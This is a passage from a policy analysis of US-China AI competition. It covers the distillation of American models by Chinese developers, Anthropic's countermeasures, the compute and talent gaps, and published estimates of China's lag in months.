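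How much of this DeepSeek worked out by itself is disputed. Its own innovations include GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several attempts at the same problem against each other. It also trained on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls. But the NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that DeepSeek had been distilling American models since at least late 2024 to make training data for R1. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of that data.

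The agencies' list of sources weakens their case on R1. They say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models for R1 and V3, but most of those models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1. Their outputs may have gone into later versions, but they cannot explain the original. R1 is good evidence that a rival can match a new kind of model within months on a smaller budget, but poor evidence of how the rival did it.

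Open weights give a rival the architecture and the trained model, but usually not the training data or the full recipe. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, find that the best of other developers' fine-tuned versions of open models repeatedly match or beat the official releases, with the largest gains among small models. They also find that developers in both countries use Chinese and American open models. Since Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open models, more know-how probably leaves China this way than enters it. That could change, because Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is moving toward closed releases.

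### Distillation

To distill a model, a developer collects the model's answers, along with its written reasoning where possible. The developer discards the bad ones, often using another model, and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the other the student. In the strict sense, distillation trains the student to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to a model don't usually reveal these probabilities in full, so their rivals mostly train on the text alone.

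Distillation is an ordinary technique that American companies use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Chinese researchers openly describe distilling American models, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI previewed o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

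The dispute over distillation is about scale and concealment. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns at around the same time, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

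Anthropic's later figures are much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had named seven Chinese developers. It had attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, more than 23 million to Moonshot over the same months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks. By Anthropic's account, Infobae adds, Alibaba used Claude not only for training data but also to build its training infrastructure and to research architectures and reinforcement-learning environments.

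The American agencies go further than the companies, saying that six Chinese developers, "likely with Chinese government awareness", have made distillation the core of their strategy. A US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, telling Reuters that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

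Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and nobody outside the company has verified its counts. SCSP, a Washington policy group that wants to protect the American lead, labels them provider-reported allegations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). It also notes that benchmark scores cannot separate China's own progress from gains through distillation. Still, several American companies have reported campaigns and Chinese papers describe the method, so it is hard to doubt that distillation is common, though it is much less clear how much it contributes to China's progress.

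### What a student model can learn

The best public evidence on the size of the gain comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI compares their scores on three tests. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, MATH has easier competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25 percent.

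| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of R1's ability on MATH but scores not far above chance on GPQA. Even the largest, which has nearly as many active weights as R1, scores nine points below R1 on GPQA. Distillation saves a huge amount of compute on some narrow skills but much less on broad ones.

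Distilling a model takes little data. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long on average as MiniMax's, they would total more than a trillion tokens.

Distillation has other limits. Student models may do well on the benchmarks that their developers aim for and worse elsewhere. Learning to reason across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build its own training environments and find the compute to use them. A leader can also withhold its best models, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

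### The countermeasures of 2026

Anthropic has concentrated on protecting Claude's written reasoning, the most valuable material for training a student model. According to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, uses a classifier to block extraction attempts, and bans, limits or charges persistent offenders. Anthropic says that the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests and that the company has turned away significant revenue.

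Anthropic measured the 90 to 99 percent itself, on its own platform. By the rough count above, a 99 percent cut in the tokens Alibaba collected would still leave more than 10 billion, over twice what it takes to distill R1. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic expects a permanent game of cat and mouse and has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defenses.

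Distillers can also switch to another company's model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report from The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's flagship model after Anthropic tightened its defenses, and relied heavily on that model's outputs to train their latest models. The report is based on anonymous sources, and no public technical evidence confirms it. Blocking accounts also doesn't prevent distillers from buying conversations from third parties, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers much harder to stop.

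This is why the American agencies want companies to share intelligence with each other and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. Distillation is not illegal, according to Reuters, but Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that covert distillation campaigns are illegal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions in cases that amount to theft, and China has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain its models.

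### Why catching up does not close a tenfold gap

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether outspent developers can catch up by innovating faster than richer rivals, replicating those rivals' innovations, or training on the outputs of their models. Each strategy narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. If both become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in effective compute stays tenfold.

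Epoch AI sees no reason to expect developers with less compute to innovate faster, and suspects they innovate more slowly. Replication helps, but it takes time. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would move further ahead in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they still need to do research despite copying. The leaders also copy from the followers, which is easy when the followers publish their weights.

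Training on a stronger model's outputs is the most promising of these routes. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, which Epoch AI treats as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. Another clue is that human voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though GPT-5-mini is plausibly several times smaller. Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in effective compute by a factor of several without closing it. If it made a follower four times as efficient, for example, the leader would still have 2.5 times as much effective compute.

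These are rough numbers from a handful of benchmarks, and Epoch AI does not rule out a breakthrough that would change its conclusion. The tenfold gap is compatible with a 60-fold saving a year because the catch-up rates describe how soon a follower can match a model the leader has already built, while Epoch AI asks whether the follower can match the leader's current one.

### Does compute produce algorithms?

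Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favor of tighter export controls, claims that algorithmic progress depends on compute and multiplies its effect, but cannot replace it. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If that is right, export controls slow China's algorithmic progress as well as its training runs. The opposing view is that scarcity makes developers inventive, so the controls lead Chinese companies to get more out of fewer chips.

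Epoch AI's evidence mostly supports the first view. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and some methods can be shown to work only at large scale. The Transformer design behind today's language models, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. But those companies also had many of the best researchers, so we can't tell from these examples how much compute contributed. Compute does not guarantee good methods either. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

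Scarcity could also plausibly encourage new algorithms, because a failed experiment in a small training run wastes little. A developer with few chips can therefore try an unusual design that a company with an enormous run would avoid. Jin and colleagues find that after the American controls of October 2022, Chinese research shifted toward topics such as compressing models and running them efficiently. Around the main American policy announcements, Chinese developers also copied open language-model projects to work on much more often than before, while American developers' copying barely increased. These are associations and may not be effects of the controls. Jin and colleagues also measured what researchers worked on, and a country can publish more about efficiency without becoming more efficient than its rival.

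Both claims can be true, since scarcity affects which methods researchers look for and compute affects how many they can test. For scarcity to close the gap, Chinese developers would have to keep finding efficient methods faster than American companies could adopt them, which is harder when they publish those methods, as DeepSeek does. The record so far doesn't suggest that they are managing this. Epoch AI's weak guess is that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the overall compute gap has. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening.

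The compute argument will become stronger if AI systems do more of the research. A developer with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers, and that model may be better than anything its rivals can use. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the effect as perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years.

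## Where are the researchers, and what is a lead in talent worth?

People still come up with most of the methods that AI companies use, so a country's algorithms depend on its researchers. China educates far more of the world's top AI researchers than the United States does and now employs more of them too, but American companies build the most capable models. Which country leads in talent therefore depends on whether analysts compare where researchers studied, where they work, or where the few hundred people who build the most advanced models work.

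### Where researchers studied and where they work

The longest-running data come from the author lists of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of 675 authors from the 2019 conference, using the country of a person's first degree as a rough proxy for origin. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) did the same for 2022. After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China continued the series. Their Carnegie Endowment report, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), covers 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference.

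The 2019 shares in the table come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* Some of the later shares come from counts in the Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

| Share of traced NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 20% | 13% |
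| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |

China already led in 2019 when researchers are counted by where they earned their first degree, but it overtook the United States by place of work only after 2022. The American share fell even though more researchers were working in the United States, because the conference grew 2.7-fold in three years. If the traced authors are typical, the number working in the United States rose from about 4,400 to 8,700, and the number in China from about 2,600 to 10,500. They may not be typical, since the analysts could trace only people who keep up a structured profile of their education and jobs.

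Being a NeurIPS author is also less of a distinction now that the conference accepts 5,823 papers, up from 2,671 in 2022. That year MacroPolo looked separately at roughly the top 2 percent of researchers and found that far more of them still worked in the United States than in any other country.

China relies almost entirely on its own graduates. Of the traced authors who work in China, 97 percent also earned their first degree there, compared with 34 percent for the United States. China now keeps 69 percent of its graduates, up from 57 percent in 2022, while the United States keeps 89 percent. The Carnegie Endowment finds that the United States has had a net gain of 2,145 traced authors through migration and China a net loss of 1,729. For every American-educated author in China, there are 30 Chinese-educated authors in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

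Broader headcounts disagree widely. The research-data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix's summary of a Washington Post article by Ma. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 220,520 AI "authors and inventors" in the United States, using data from Zeki, which identifies talent only outside China. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) states that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers "of any country by far", but the data behind that claim do not cover China.

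### Arrivals and departures

The most quoted figure on migration comes from the same Stanford summary, which reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) repeats this as a drop in arrivals, but adds that more researchers still enter the country than leave.

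The full report plots net flow (arrivals minus departures) as a 12-month rolling average, which fell 92 percent from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The headline percentages appear to describe this curve from an earlier starting point. If so, they could reflect more departures as well as fewer arrivals. If the average is of monthly figures, as the label suggests, the United States went from gaining about 3,900 people a year to gaining about 300. Arrivals still exceeded departures in 2025. Since Zeki does not identify talent in China, the figure is a poor guide to movement between China and the United States.

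Sheehan and Zhuang measured departures directly by tracking the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were doing research at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. Some of the ten are very influential, including Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI. But the main American loss seems to happen earlier, when Chinese graduates decide not to move to the United States.

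Ma and Yang suggest that this is because graduates can find jobs more easily in China's booming AI industry and because American visas are harder to get, especially for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. The United States has suspended entry for certain Chinese students and researchers since 2020, and Ma wants it to revoke that order. The Trump administration has also set a $100,000 fee for visas for foreign talent. A business professor told Ostrovsky's magazine that this could hurt American innovation. The NeurIPS data are not enough to separate the effect of American visa rules from the effect of Chinese jobs.

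Beijing, meanwhile, has made it harder for AI talent to leave. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026, says that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad. By September the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people the curbs cover. Since September 15, formal rules have also allowed exit bans on people China considers a danger to its industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

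These curbs may keep senior people in China, but they could also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that moves back to China "might be one way journeys". Ambitious engineers may also leave earlier, before the authorities consider them important.

### The people who build the most advanced models

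Conference data are a poor guide to the staff of the leading AI companies, which publish less of their influential work than they used to. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, even though their share of notable models kept growing. Google topped the NeurIPS ranking of institutions in 2022, and Peking University topped it in 2025. Part of China's gain may therefore come from American companies publishing less.

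DeepSeek names its contributors on its papers, so outsiders can study its staff. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), from the Hoover Institution and Stanford, examines the researchers named on the company's first five major papers. Of the 211 researchers analyzed, 197 had a current or past affiliation with a Chinese institution, and more than half had never left China for study or work, according to The Decoder's *US think tank warns of reverse brain drain in China's AI sector*. Only 24 percent had ties to the United States, and most of those had spent just one year there.

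The Hoover Institution (2026) has extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) have spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers belong to this group. The 80 authors with any American affiliation are the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* therefore exaggerates in describing DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China".

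Johnston and Zegart also conclude that the United States has a retention problem, because 70.3 percent of the researchers in their sample who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. This conclusion does not follow, because they sampled only people who had written papers for DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and so left out Chinese researchers who stayed in America and worked for American companies. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and found that most had stayed. The DeepSeek study is much better evidence for its other conclusion, that China can staff a leading laboratory largely with people who never left.

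Evidence on American companies is patchier. Phoenix cites a leaked list in which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, and a finding by The Economist that 15 percent of GPT-5's contributors had at least one Chinese degree. American companies depend on Chinese-educated researchers, though to very different extents.

### What people carry with them

The unpublished know-how that experienced people take to a new job includes knowledge of failures, such as which promising ideas did not work and how a training run behaves shortly before it goes wrong. Companies have little reason to publish their failures, so a newcomer has to repeat them or hire someone who has already seen them.

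The clearest recent case of such a move is Yao Shunyu, a top OpenAI researcher who left for Tencent and became its chief AI scientist, as KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author on widely cited papers, then founded Moonshot in China in 2023. Researchers also bring know-how from China to the United States. He Kaiming was at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing when he and his colleagues published ResNet, a design for training very deep neural networks that influenced almost every later generative model. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind.

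It is hard to say how much any one of these people transferred, because nobody can observe what Tencent would have built without Yao. Sheehan estimates that Chinese researchers as a group do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and doubts that anything they could take home would match this contribution. If he is right, the United States would lose more than it protected by vetting them so strictly that it drove them away.

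### Talent against chips

According to Brookings, cultural and structural conditions are at the core of the competition, not chips or subsidies. Zegart and Johnston similarly argue that export controls and spending on compute are not enough to meet the challenge of China's homegrown talent.

The heads of Chinese laboratories mostly emphasize chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that at a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute. He added that Chinese companies use most of their compute to serve daily demand, which leaves little for next-generation research. Speakers at the conference put the chance of a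 Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at under 20 percent.

Some of them also saw a problem with how Chinese companies use their people. Yao, who was more optimistic than the others, said Chinese teams are experts at getting the most out of a few chips but lack "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". Tang Jie of Zhipu had high hopes for researchers born in the 1990s and 2000s if the pressure to keep delivering products eases. By these accounts, China has enough able people but gives them too little room for risky research. Scarce compute is one cause.

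These executives have an interest in blaming chips, because they would benefit from looser export controls and because a shortage excuses coming second. But the comparison between the countries supports their claim. China has more NeurIPS authors than the United States but a tenth of the compute, or roughly a twelfth as much per author. If the number of researchers decided the matter, China would now be ahead, but its models are months behind. Still, even allowing for distillation, China could hardly have stayed that close with so few chips unless its researchers were very good.

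The two claims also fit together, because a better method is worth more to a developer with more compute. A researcher who finds a way to save 1 percent of computing costs saves $100 million on a $10 billion budget, but only $10 million on a $1 billion budget. This helps explain why American companies offer what Walsh calls "sport star salaries" of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. For the same reason, large supplies of chips would make China's researchers more productive right away, whereas the United States would need many years to train as many people as China has.

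### Safety researchers

None of these headcounts lists people who work on AI safety separately, so a general lead in talent is very weak evidence of how many of them a country has. That number depends both on how many people could do the work and on what employers and governments pay for.

The nearest available measure of safety researchers by country is a count of papers on responsible AI at selected conferences. China produced 812 in 2025 and the United States 394, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026), a newsletter's summary of Stanford's figures. A year earlier China had 322 and the United States 788. The number of safety researchers in a country is unlikely to halve within a year, so the swing probably reflects which papers the conferences accepted, or how Stanford classified them, more than people changing fields. The category is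 also broad, covering bias and governance as well as alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

Researchers anywhere can use a published safety method, so it may not matter much which country produced it. But testing an unreleased model requires people with access to it, usually inside the company that built it. That work depends on how many safety staff a handful of companies employ, which can't be determined from conference papers.

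### AI systems as researchers

All of these counts are based on the assumption that people do the research. The talent data contain some evidence that this is changing, because Ma and Yang used AI tools to trace more than three times as many careers as the previous edition covered. However, the tools replaced clerical work, not a scientist's judgment about what to test. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that AI's effect on research was not yet game-changing, but that may already be out of date.

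The high salaries that companies pay top researchers suggest that AI systems can't yet replace them, since companies would otherwise have little reason to pay so much. But AI could replace more junior staff while pay at the top stays high, because a scientist who directs many AI agents can get more done than one who directs a few junior engineers. Research engineers are probably easier to replace than the scientists who choose the experiments. If AI did the engineers' work, a team could run many more experiments without hiring anybody, and a count of researchers wouldn't show the change.

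## How many months ahead do these advantages add up to?

Judging by the models both countries had released by late 2026, the American capability lead is roughly six to eight months. Published estimates from that year range from about one month to nine, because analysts choose different tests, models and dates, and some forecast the lead instead of measuring it.

### What analysts have measured

Epoch AI has the longest record. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, using a method that scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous analyst's essay, explains. Epoch estimates a difficulty for each benchmark, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability:

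expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

It then finds the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. A model doesn't have to take every test, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each test counts.

To convert a Chinese model's score into a lag in months, an analyst looks up when an American model first reached that score. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, scores 144.6. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had passed that level on April 16, so DeepSeek was seven and a half months behind. But Epoch's range for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2. The lag is under five months if the top of the range is right, and at least ten if the bottom is.

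Averaging over many models makes the figure more reliable. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Fist and colleagues put the lag at around eight months, citing an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute, which looked only at cyber tasks, put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

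Estimates from former US officials and DeepSeek range from three to nine months. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said "six to nine months", according to 80,000 Hours. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months in October. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released V4, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

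The main evidence that the gap has closed comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. According to MeriTalk, Stanford's AI Index reported that the top American model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, and that the United States and China had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Rogelberg concluded that China had "nearly closed" the gap.

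The percentage is misleading, however, because Arena uses a chess-style rating, in which only the difference between two ratings means anything. Heffernan gives the ratings as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing how often voters prefer each model. A difference of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time, as often as they preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini. So Arena shows that most people notice little difference between the best models on the questions they ask, which matters a lot for selling chatbots, but it is much weaker evidence about the hardest tasks.

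The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 reopened the argument. Moonshot claimed the model was comparable to the best American ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). It ranked third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, 37 days after Claude Fable 5 came out. But a joint US-UK government assessment found its cyber capabilities were significantly below those of the latest American models, Heffernan reports.

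By autumn the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Intelligence Index and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its methodology, which accounts for some of the difference. The article also mentions a forecast that the gap could be nine months if American companies manage to stop distillation. The closest it comes to a measurement is Epoch's comparison of Zhipu's GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5, which puts the lag at six to seven months, about the same as the long-run average.

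| Who | What they compared | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models on ECI, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models on ECI, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, cited by Fist and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV | Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
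| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on ECI, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch AI, reported by Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of benchmarks matters most. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on one index and about five months behind on the other. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and 24 tested vision or the ability to act as an agent. scaling01 points out that none tested cyber skills, biology, long documents or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths. scaling01 therefore treats it as a measure of everyday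 usefulness and prefers ECI for general capability.

Those figures for K3 depend on the dates of the nearest American models, and developers release models in jumps. scaling01 also fitted trend lines through each country's best models and estimated a lag of 6.1 months on ECI and 2.9 on Artificial Analysis. If those trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on Artificial Analysis in late 2027 but never on ECI. A few months later the gap on Artificial Analysis was large, although its new methodology makes the scores hard to compare, so these extrapolations deserve little trust.

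Release dates can also hide part of the lead. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Measured from the announcement, DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than eleven months behind o3 instead of seven and a half, though OpenAI may have changed the model before releasing it. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its limited release in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason, but that figure is a personal estimate. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the lead could also be smaller than release dates suggest. Carlos Perez, a security researcher, told The Cipher Brief that the actual gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

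Some estimates measure China's lag by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and some American models are open. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points since January 2026, and it puts the lag at four months. Together these figures imply that closed models were improving by about 24 points a year. Moonshot's models have improved by 13.8 points a year, according to scaling01's fit, and at that rate a Chinese developer would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

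The last calculation estimates a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability. Most published gaps are backward-looking and measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. The forward-looking gap is longer if the follower is improving more slowly than the leader did over the same range. scaling01 estimates that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its release, with a 90 percent range of about nine to 14 months. Fist and colleagues expect Chinese organizations to have a matching model by the end of 2026. Anyone preparing defenses against a dangerous capability needs the forward-looking figure, since it estimates the time left to prepare.

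### Converting compute into months

The measured gap can be compared with the gap that the American advantage in compute should produce. In symbols, effective compute (*E*) combines training compute (*C*) and algorithmic efficiency (*A*):

*E* = *C* × *A*

Suppose the leader has *R* times as much effective compute as the follower, and that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. The follower's effective compute today is the leader's divided by *R*. The leader's effective compute *T* years ago was today's divided by *g*^*T*. The follower is therefore where the leader was *T* years ago when *g*^*T* equals *R*, so

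*T* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

If the compute used for the largest models grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold (the older of the two estimates for frontier developers), *g* is 15. For two countries with equally good algorithms, a tenfold advantage in compute then gives a lead of ln(10) / ln(15) = 0.85 years, or 10.2 months. With the newer estimate of sixfold growth in efficiency, *g* is 30 and the lead falls to 8.1 months. The table also includes a slower case, in which compute grows only 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips does.

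| Yearly growth of compute and efficiency | 10-fold advantage | 16-fold advantage | 100-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold and 3-fold | 12.1 months | 14.5 months | 24.1 months |
| 5-fold and 3-fold | 10.2 months | 12.3 months | 20.4 months |
| 5-fold and 6-fold | 8.1 months | 9.8 months | 16.2 months |

The lead in months grows with the logarithm of the advantage in effective compute, so raising that advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the lead. Faster progress shortens the lead, even if the advantage stays the same.

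Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* more generously counts a tenfold advantage as one to two years. Growth in compute alone, at fivefold a year, gives a lag in that range, since ln(10) / ln(5) is about 1.4 years, or 17 months. But according to the essay, most advances in one country quickly reach the other. If so, the follower can use today's better algorithms, which the leader's older models lacked, and the lag is shorter than 17 months.

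Talent has no term of its own in the formula but affects it through *A*. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends the forecasting group's scenario of a US-China race, argues that China's researchers can't make up for its lack of chips. The group models a future in which AI systems enlarge the pool of top researchers a thousandfold, and finds that progress speeds up only 25-fold because experiments still need compute. It concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent "barely even registers". This seems too strong, because if the same power law held at smaller scales, four times as many researchers would nearly double the speed of algorithmic progress. The group's other argument, that methods leak quickly in both directions, is better.

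### How much ground Chinese developers make up

At fifteenfold annual growth, an eight-month lag corresponds to an effective advantage of 15^(8/12), or about 6.1. If the United States has ten times the compute, Chinese developers must be recovering a factor of 10 / 6.1, or about 1.6, by other means. This factor depends heavily on the assumed lag and compute ratio.

| Observed lag | Effective advantage | Factor recovered if compute ratio is 10 | Factor recovered if compute ratio is 16 |
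|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| 6.5 months | 4.3 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 8 months | 6.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a tenfold compute advantage accounts for almost all of an eight-month lag. The recovered factor is a remainder, so it includes every error in the other numbers and everything the formula leaves out, such as better Chinese engineering, cheaper data and distillation.

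The Institute for Progress (IFP), the source of the 16-fold ratio and the 13-month lead, has tried to estimate how much distillation reduces that lead. According to ChinaTalk, the ratio compares the top developers in each country and includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the 13 months come from how capability has grown with compute in the past. The formula gives 12.3 months, so the two methods roughly agree. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, IFP concludes that distillation reduces the lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves 6.5 months, very close to the measured gap.

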